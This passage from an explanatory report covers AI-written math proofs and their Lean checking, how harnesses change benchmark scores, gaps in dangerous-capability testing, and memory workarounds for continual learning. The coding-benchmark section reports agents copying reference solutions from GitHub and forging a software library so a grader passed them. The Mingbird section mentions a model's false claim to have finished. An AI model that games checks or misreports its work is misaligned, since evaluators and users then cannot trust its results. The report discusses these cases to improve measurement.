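On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) made a much larger claim, announcing a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite in a finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The proof relies on an outside force pushing the fluid, which the prize rules allow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalisation and checking took another 17. Most of the work came before the formal proof, whereas in AlphaProof Lean guided the search at every step.

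### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result used computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

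OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on the same construction. Mint reports that the company revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the majority that had no Lean proof. He also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which would show how selective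 the collection is.

Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, about 2%, have been withdrawn or revised, but the actual error rate may be higher, because experts found these problems within days or weeks and reading all the papers properly takes much longer. Some of the papers are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage", while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

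### When a checked proof proves the wrong thing

A Lean proof establishes only the statement as written in Lean, which may differ from the intended one. For example, the claim that n − 5 is never negative when n is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) is false in ordinary arithmetic, because 2 − 5 = −3. But Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so its subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 5 = 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof of the claim. A proof can also be valid but useless if its assumptions contradict each other, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

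The clearest example of how to deal with this risk is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

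- **The statement.** Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which experts had carefully examined.
- **Compilation.** Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- **The match.** Volunteers put Mathlib's version into a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
- **The proof.** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted every step.

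Sutherland also published his own check. He found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to the Hong Kong news site unwire.hk (2026). This rules out another possible trick, in which the author adds the desired conclusion, or something close to it, as an extra assumption.

Because the statement was short and already in Mathlib, people could check it without reading the proof. Other problems are harder to state. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a rigorous mathematical basis. Five outside physicists took until 10 November to be satisfied that the Lean version matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI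 had not released. The result covers only the first half of the prize problem.

A proof can also depend on something outside the proof file. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper that claims the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that a key step relies on a file of numerical data they had not yet released, so nobody else could fully check the result.

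### When the paper and the code disagree

Even if the formal statement of a theorem is right, its Lean proof may differ from the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a small example, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. At x = 0, this factorisation gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, but that is not evidence that the written proof is correct.

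They found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The paper sums terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, whereas the Lean proof uses a series with a fourth power, which requires the extra derivative. The Lean version of a later bound on the pressure contains an extra quantity and follows a substantially different argument.

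Bastounis and colleagues explain how such differences arise. The AI system uses the paper as a guide and revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the code still follows the paper, and a mistake in the paper gives the system a reason to find a different proof. They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, a problem that no algorithm can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and they were still able to compare these two proofs.

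Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch therefore casts little doubt on the theorem. But it matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or reuse one of its lemmas, because Lean has not checked the paper's arguments as written.

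Lean can certify a proof that mathematicians do not yet understand. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude had worked out, and he has not released a full written version. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Mathematicians hoped that a proof of the hypothesis would give them ideas they could use elsewhere, which a Lean certificate does not provide.

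### Checkers outside mathematics

Outside mathematics, software has the checkers most similar to those used for mathematical proofs. Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify that programs would work as intended, and engineers have used other proof assistants to verify the CompCert compiler and seL4, the core of an operating system. Chip designers use logical solvers to look for inputs on which a circuit gives a wrong result. These proofs cover every possible input, including cases that nobody thought to test.

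A program's formal specification can also differ from what people intended. A proof that the program meets its specification does not guarantee any requirement the specification leaves out, such as keeping a password secret. Writing a complete specification is often harder than stating a theorem, because users often disagree about what a program should do, while mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem means.

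Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable. A solver can confirm that a predicted drug dose follows from a set of equations, but only measurements on patients can show whether the equations describe the body well enough.

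## How much of a score comes from the model and how much from the system around it?

Nearly every score in the preceding sections measures a language model and its harness together. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into six parts: what the model observes, what stays in its context window, the loop that runs it, the actions it can take, the files and other state it leaves behind, and the checks on its work.

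There is generally no fixed percentage of a score that belongs to the model. Suppose an old model scores 10% in a plain harness and 30% in a better one, while a new model scores 50% and 90%. Replacing both the old model and the plain harness adds 80 points. The new model contributes 40 of those points if it is introduced first, but 60 if the harness is improved first. Researchers can measure the effect of changing only the model or only the harness, but the result depends on which harness or model they hold fixed.

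### ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses

The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, the set of small unfamiliar games from the first section. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the median for people who completed the level. ARC Prize publishes some of the games and keeps others, the Semi-Private set, for its leaderboard. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with ARC Prize's official harness, which gave models no tools.

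OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the harness, which deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans and inferences that led to those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the record of the model's early moves.

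OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. One, retained reasoning, keeps the model's earlier private reasoning available at later steps. The other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs of human play that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI ran this test on its own model and reported only a combined result, so each setting's contribution is unclear.

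The Decoder compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, the record at the time. The two scores come from different games and harnesses as well as different models, because Opus 5 played the Semi-Private games in the official harness. The Decoder also quotes ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, who saw "a potential parity issue" if each provider's models run with different settings, but found this acceptable as long as the settings and the cost are clear.

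*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from ARC Prize's September tests of the model with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness adds retained reasoning and compaction. "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Adapter score (%) | Standard cost ($ thousand) | Adapter cost ($ thousand) |
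|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results from each harness. At the same effort setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at "max" to about 80 at "low". ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once, so the differences of a point or two among the adapter scores may be due to chance.

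The bottom row is the most surprising because a model with reasoning effort set to "none" should have little private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction and a better record of past moves may explain much of the gain, or the "none" setting may still leave some hidden state that the adapter carries over. ARC Prize reports no run with only one of the two features, and it doesn't explain why Astra did worse at "low" than at "none" in the Standard harness. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately writes more of its thinking into the visible notes, which that harness preserves.

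The adapter also made the runs cheaper at every effort level, because the model remembered its conclusions and did not have to work them out again on every move. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

ARC Prize now publishes both results because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness gives all models the same minimal interface, which allows direct comparison between providers. It supplies everything a player needs to solve a game and lets the model choose what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. The adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize does not regard either score as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules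 and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's own earlier coverage, points out that these scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. That 55-point gain is larger than the 37-point gap between Astra's two best scores, so the newer model accounts for a large part of the improvement, despite what the TNW headline suggests.

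Some of that improvement may come from practice. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no sign that it used the actual games. Astra also came out after the format was public. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with two other models. Keeping the harness fixed rules out harness changes as the cause of a higher score, but it can't show whether a model has become better at unfamiliar games in general or only at games of this type.

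Accounts also differ on how exclusive the adapter is. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as a proprietary layer that rival developers cannot use, while TNW says it relies on documented features that any developer can call. Both may be partly right, because anyone can use the features with OpenAI's models, but a rival would need its own equivalent to carry a different model's private reasoning from one step to the next.

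### The model's own work and outside help

Retained reasoning and a code interpreter are both additions to a harness, but only the interpreter does computation for the model. Retained reasoning gives the model back text it wrote earlier and adds no facts about the game. Without it, the model has to rely on its notes, like a chess player who forgets every thought after each move, so a low score partly reflects how well the model keeps notes.

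A code sandbox, by contrast, executes programs, so it supplies exact computation from outside the model. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with such a sandbox, where Astra wrote its own solvers and planners for the games. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The testers did remember what they had been thinking a moment before, and in that respect the adapter is closer to the human test conditions than the Standard harness.

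Compaction is harder to classify. The summary contains only material from the model's own history, but choosing what to keep from thousands of moves is useful work, and a provider can design software to do it well. ARC Prize also can't read the private reasoning that passes between requests, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI to say what it contains.

A harness can also contain its designers' solution to the task. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize barred custom harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's general intelligence rather than the human intelligence built into a task-specific system. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet, quoted by Noqta, distinguishes harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark"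 from general settings available to anyone who uses a provider's models.

Two elaborate harnesses for Claude Opus 5 are near that line. NVIDIA says its AVO agent system raised the model's score from about 30% to 100%, and Strands Agents reports 99.95% with an open-source harness. Both figures are self-reported. Outside developers normally have access only to the public games, whereas the 30% baseline comes from the Semi-Private set, so the scores before and after may come from different sets of games. If the gains hold up on games the developers had never seen, they would be strong evidence that Opus 5 had far more ability than its score with the Standard harness suggested. The Duke result is a reason for caution if the developers refined their systems on the same games they report scores for.

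### Three harnesses on GAIA

ARC-AGI-3 is an unusual task, and most of the comparisons on it come from companies with a product to sell. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, an independent researcher, ran a controlled test on more ordinary work. GAIA contains questions for a general assistant that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace fixed his hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data, and compared three harnesses:

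- **ReAct** is the single loop of reasoning and tool calls from the second section.
- **Planner-Actor-Rater** has one role write a plan, a second carry it out with tools, and a third judge the answer and ask for more work if necessary.
- **Planner-then-executor** has the model write a full plan without tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

He ran five models in each harness on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error. The table gives the Level 2 results, calculated from his counts, and excludes runs that a software fault broke.

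| Model | ReAct (%) | Planner-Actor-Rater (%) | Planner-then-executor (%) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 |

Opus 4.7's score changed by 28 points when only the harness changed. The highest-scoring model also depended on the harness. GPT-5.5 led in ReAct, Opus 4.7 in Planner-Actor-Rater and Gemini in planner-then-executor. With 86 questions, some of these leads are within the margin of error, but the 28-point change is not. Testing Opus in ReAct and Gemini in planner-then-executor would have shown a 30-point difference between them, most of which disappears when both models use planner-then-executor.

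Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among the three Claude models, this held at Level 1, where the largest gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not at Level 2, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. He concludes that the harness's effect won't necessarily shrink as models improve.

That conclusion depends heavily on ReAct, which had different tools from the other two harnesses. It had an interactive web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. Starace acknowledges this limitation and considers the comparison between the other two harnesses more reliable because their tools were the same. Between those two, Opus's Level 2 scores differed by about 1 point, Sonnet's by 3, GPT-5.5's by 4, Gemini's by 11 and Haiku's by 26. At Level 1, Haiku's scores differed by 25 points and no other model's by more than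 3. So with the same tools, the weakest model was by far the most sensitive to the choice of harness. Opus's poor result in ReAct could be due to the browser, the missing editor or the lack of a separate plan, and the study cannot separate these effects.

All five models also ran with reasoning switched off, because costs had been hard to predict in pilot runs. Models in everyday use usually reason before they act, and a model that already plans in its reasoning may gain less from a harness that makes it write a plan. The software fault broke 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two planning harnesses. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus at Level 2 falls from 28 points to 14. GAIA's answers for these questions are also public, so the models may have memorised some, though this would affect all three harnesses.

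More tool use did not bring better results. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 and 6 for the two harnesses with a plan. After a tool error, ReAct reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% for planner-then-executor.

### Coding benchmarks

Researchers have been comparing harnesses longest on programming tasks. SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project and grades the fix with the project's own tests. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent, an early harness for this benchmark, with first showing that a better interface can raise an unchanged model's score. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% in a basic set-up and 62.2% in a more carefully developed one on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of the benchmark.

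SWE-bench Verified no longer measures strong models well, so it is hard to tell from its scores whether the gap has narrowed. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) explain in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the best systems had reached the ceiling on Verified, that models may have seen the older problems in training, and that some test environments contained later code that included the fix.

Their own benchmark is a cleaned-up version of the successor, SWE-Bench Pro. They repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks because of faults, which left 642. They then ran three open models in three harnesses: mini-swe-agent, which offers little more than a command line, and Pi and OpenCode, which add special tools for reading, searching and editing files.

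| Model | mini-swe-agent (%) | Pi (%) | OpenCode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

For the two stronger models, the harness mainly affected how many tokens they used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and twice as many in mini-swe-agent, although GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three harnesses. Inkling, the weakest model, scored 7.5 points lower in its worst harness than in its best. The gap was much larger on the 51 hardest tasks, where Inkling solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in Pi.

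Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation between solved and failed attempts each factor explains. The task accounts for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Most of the rest is variation between individual runs. The study compared three capable models in three harnesses that could all run commands, on a test where most attempts succeed. The percentages would be very different if it had included a harness without code execution or a much weaker model.

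The program that grades the answers can also change a score, by crediting a model with abilities it has not shown. In an earlier round of checks, a frontier model with open internet access copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Some agents that could not download a required software library forged one, and their work passed when the grader ran in the environment they had altered. Dan and colleagues now apply each fix to a clean copy of the project before they grade it.

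### Do stronger models need less around them?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a well-known argument in his 2019 essay "The bitter lesson". He wrote that researchers since the 1950s have repeatedly tried to build human insights into their programs, and that general methods have kept overtaking these programs by using more data and computing power for search and learning. For example, early chess programs with human strategies lost to programs that learned from large numbers of games. In a November 2025 interview with Nature, reprinted in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, Sutton said that the lesson still applies and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The article also gives Stockfish, the best chess program, as a counterexample because it combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowed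 moves.

Sutton's argument gives a reason to expect planning roles in a harness to become less useful, but little reason to expect this of code interpreters or access to current information. An instruction to write a plan first, or to have a second role check the answer, encodes human advice on how to work. A model can learn such habits in training, and Guo and colleagues describe planning, checking and recovery from errors moving into the weights in this way. A code interpreter performs general computation and contains no advice about any particular task, so it is arguably the kind of resource that Sutton thinks researchers should exploit.

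Evidence from small models fits this reading. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) built a harness for models that run on a laptop. It checks, for instance, whether the required files exist before it accepts a model's claim to have finished. A model with about 2 billion parameters scored 0.82 out of 1 in this harness and 0.27 in the best of three others. In the other harnesses, the model mostly failed because it gave up, stopping within two minutes in 53 of 54 runs although it had at least 90 minutes. Across four models of up to 35 billion parameters, Mingbird averaged 0.89 and the best competitor 0.63. Its lead over that competitor was therefore at least 0.55 on the smallest model, but averaged at most 0.16 on the three larger ones.

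Wang and Huang designed both the harness and the tasks, which probably favours their system. A separate experiment is more convincing because its 18 tasks were not used in the design. Switching off five of the six completion checks lowered the score by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.25). Putting the same instructions into the prompt did not close the gap, so these small models needed a program to do the checking.

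Results for strong models vary more. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about as many coding tasks in one harness as in another, but Gemini gained 11 points on harder GAIA questions when it planned once at the start instead of using repeated rounds of review. The adapter raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by at least 36 points. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness removed information that Astra had learned to use. The adapter contains no human advice about the games, so the gain is consistent with Sutton's argument.

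A new kind of task can also make the harness important again, even for a strong model. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a Robocurve experiment in which an Astra model controlled robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, which took a median of 16.6 minutes. Modified controls let the model adjust the speed and send several commands in one response. It then succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median of 4 minutes, and the average cost fell from $164 to $13. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the drop in time and cost is large. Software that connects language models to robots is new and hasn't had the years of refinement that software for coding agents has had.

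These studies suggest that stronger models need less guidance on familiar tasks but still need memory, suitable tools and an interface that does not slow them down. Comparisons of harnesses become less informative as scores approach 100%, so small differences between harnesses on an easy benchmark are little evidence of how much the harness matters on harder work. Studies also disagree on whether changing the harness changes how models rank. Starace cites a study of 33 harnesses in which the ranking stayed stable, whereas Wang and Huang cite one of 66 model-harness combinations in which rankings reversed.

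### Measuring an addition in training compute

A gain of 10 points on one benchmark is hard to compare with a gain of 10 points on another. In 2023 Davidson and co-authors proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used to train a model in order to get the same improvement without the addition:

compute-equivalent gain = training compute of a bare model that matches the enhanced one ÷ training compute of the enhanced model

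If a model scores 40% and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 5 points, a search tool that raises the score to 45% has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, and one that raises it to 50% has a gain of 100. Davidson and co-authors estimated this gain from other people's published results for tools, prompting methods, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and better training data. Most of these additions raised scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. When an addition required fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and co-authors did not train larger models to check their estimates.

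How much tools add to a model depends strongly on the task, so no single factor describes it. In Toolformer, discussed in the second section, a small model with a calculator beat GPT-3, which is roughly 25 times larger, on arithmetic word problems. If size is a rough proxy for training compute, the calculator helped more than using about 25 times the compute would have. On general-knowledge questions, the small model trailed GPT-3 even with a search tool, so search helped less than that increase in compute would have.

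The measure also fails where more training barely helps. If ten times the compute adds only half a point, a tool that adds 5 points appears equivalent to 10 billion times the compute, because it does something that training does badly. Facts that appeared after training ended are an extreme example, since no amount of compute can extract them from older data. The measure is also hard to apply to current systems, because it requires a curve that relates training compute to the score, and companies rarely disclose how much compute they used for their leading models.

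### Under-measurement in safety tests

Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, before deciding on safeguards. These tests often have a threshold. Suppose the threshold were 50% and a model scored 33% in the tester's harness, so it was judged safe. If a better harness later raised its score to 62%, the deployed system would exceed the threshold with the same weights. The 33% and 62% are Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary programming.

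A successful attempt proves that a system can do a task, but a failed one may be the fault of the harness. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, therefore treats its results as reasonable lower bounds, according to Starace. METR spent two to three weeks of engineering work on the harness for two of the models it tested, and less on the others. An attacker with more time or a better idea could get better results from the same model.

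Harnesses also continue to improve after a model's release. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness. By September, NVIDIA was claiming 100% with the same model. Even if that figure proves too high for unfamiliar games, it illustrates how an outside team can change what a model achieves without access to its weights. Davidson and co-authors argued in 2023 that because such additions are cheap, many people can develop them, and the model's developer cannot test for all of them in advance. The problem is greater for models with published weights, because outsiders can also fine-tune them and the developer cannot withdraw them.

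A bare model can be more dangerous than the same model in a deployed harness, because a harness can restrict a model as well as help it, for example by blocking network access, requiring approval for risky actions or stopping a suspicious run. Starace also cites a study by Gringras of 62,808 test cases, which found that harnesses had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same. That study measured how safely models behave, not the most they can do when someone is trying to misuse them.

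Testers of dangerous abilities can guard against this by trying more than one harness, including the strongest available, and leaving a margin below the threshold. Starace suggests running at least one alternative, which would reveal a score that depends heavily on the set-up. It is hard to say how large the margin should be, because the gaps in this section range from about 1 point to about 80. They were largest where the weaker harness did not give the model something basic, such as the record of its earlier work, or accepted a small model's false claim to have finished. Testers can look for such faults by reading the transcripts of failed attempts, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

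## Can notes, files and search stand in for learning?

A language model's weights stay fixed during use, so anything a system learns while working has to be kept in its context window or in storage outside the model. Continual learning is the ability to keep improving through experience. Most systems in use imitate it with saved text and files, but researchers disagree about whether these can replace a memory that changes the model itself.

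Developers could update the weights during use instead. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) lists three ways to do so: further training on new information, editing the weights that encode a fact, and distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the information were still in its context. Such updates can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages older knowledge. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a fact stored in the weights, such as a user's birthday, is hard to find or delete, and that each new fact requires more training. External storage uses more resources per query, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), but people can inspect it and, in principle, undo a change.

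### How each substitute loses information

Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant on its first day that a supplier called Harlow quotes prices before tax, but only on orders placed before July. The simplest way to retain this information is to leave the whole conversation in the context window. The exact words are still there in August, but the model has to pick them out from everything else in the window, and each new token takes more computation to produce as the history grows.

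When the context window fills up, compaction might keep the rule about Harlow but drop the July condition, and the assistant would then get the later invoices wrong.

A note file is text that the model writes as it works and that the harness later puts back into the context. The file outlasts a session, but the model has to pick out, at the time, the facts that will matter later. Old notes can also contradict newer ones.

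Retrieval keeps everything in a store and puts only a few passages into the context, usually those most similar to the current task. If Harlow changes its name, retrieval may miss the rule when an invoice arrives under the new name, and the assistant gets no sign that anything is missing.

A skill library stores procedures, often as programs. An early example is Voyager, a 2023 system from NVIDIA and several universities in which GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing code. When a program worked, Voyager saved it with a short description, and for each new task it retrieved the programs whose descriptions were most relevant. New programs could build on earlier ones by calling them. Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. *Memento-Skills* (2026) applies the same principle to present-day agents. The model stays fixed, but its behaviour changes with the skills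 it retrieves. A saved skill runs the same way every time, which is both a strength and a weakness. A program that adds tax to Harlow's invoices would keep doing so after July unless its code included the date.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that most work on skill libraries relies on other language models or separate validation tasks to judge success. In ordinary use, an agent often gets only a correction or a complaint, and it may save a skill that only appeared to work.

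### A budget for six months of work

Suppose the assistant handles 40 tasks a day, and each produces 5,000 tokens of messages, tool results and reasoning. That makes 200,000 tokens a day, so a context window of 1 million tokens is full after five working days. Six months, or about 125 working days, comes to 5,000 tasks and 25 million tokens.

If a summary of all this can fill half the context window, each task gets 100 tokens, or about 75 words, so the summary has to drop 98% of the text. Much of that text, such as long file listings, is worthless, but a 75-word summary will often record what the assistant decided but leave out its reasons and the alternatives that failed.

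Repeated summarising adds to the loss. With half the window occupied, the other half fills every two and a half days, so there are about 50 compactions in six months. If a detail has an independent 98% chance of surviving each compaction, it has only a 36% chance of surviving all 50. A searchable store avoids this because it keeps the originals. But half a window holds only 100 of the 5,000 tasks in full, so the assistant has to find the right ones.

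### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition of AGI covers ten mental abilities, call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to cover for a serious weakness in another and so creates a brittle illusion of generality. One example is using a very long context, a form of working memory, in place of long-term storage. They argue that this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

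The other contortion Hendrycks and colleagues describe is search, which they say hides two problems: models cannot reliably recall what their weights contain, and they have no updatable memory of their own private experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that training can keep adjusting while the original weights stay fixed.

GPT-5 scored 0% on all three parts of the memory test: linking new pieces of information (4 points), remembering the gist of stories and events (3 points) and recalling things exactly (3 points). In one example, a user asks for an address mentioned earlier in the day, and in another, for a balance sheet in a new format discussed that week.

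The zero partly reflects the ban on tools for these items. A note file could easily hold the address. The balance sheet is harder, because the assistant has to find the discussion and then apply a procedure from it, but good notes might be enough for that too. Hendrycks and colleagues' more important claim is that such workarounds fail as experience accumulates over weeks. Because this is a prediction about performance, experiments can test it under any definition of intelligence.

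### Practice and written instructions

Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument in an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models for jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post, and he rated the models 5 out of 10 at these jobs. His main complaint was that they did not improve, while his human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things about his taste and his audience.

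Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will learn the instrument from the notes, however good they become, because learning it requires playing, listening and adjusting.

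The comparison is not entirely fair. Playing a saxophone depends on muscle control that nobody can put into words, whereas most office work is already done through text. Patel's experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is more relevant. After compacting their session into a summary, the agent would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on, because the summary omitted the reason for it.

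He also describes a case where a model did learn. While they were writing an essay together, the model's first few paragraphs were bad, and he replaced them with his own. After about four paragraphs its suggestions became useful, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. A harness that saved the full conversation could preserve some of this improvement, but only until there were too many conversations to fit in the model's context window.

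Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. In a December 2025 update on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected developers to release early versions of continual learning in 2026 and thought human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

### The case that context is enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered Patel in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that training already gives models far broader knowledge than any person has, and that they also learn from what is in their context. He said learning from context is like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". A million tokens of context can amount to days or weeks of human reading. He thought training and learning from context together "may just be enough" for AI at the level of a "country of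 geniuses in a data center".

Amodei's main evidence was programming. A new engineer might need six months to understand a large codebase, while a model can read it into its context and start work. Amodei said that users of Claude Code rarely complain about its lack of experience at their company. Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code is an external memory that most other jobs lack. Amodei answered that the example still shows that reading is enough wherever the relevant information is available. He imagined that a model replacing a video editor would study the history of past edits, read the audience's comments and ask the staff questions.

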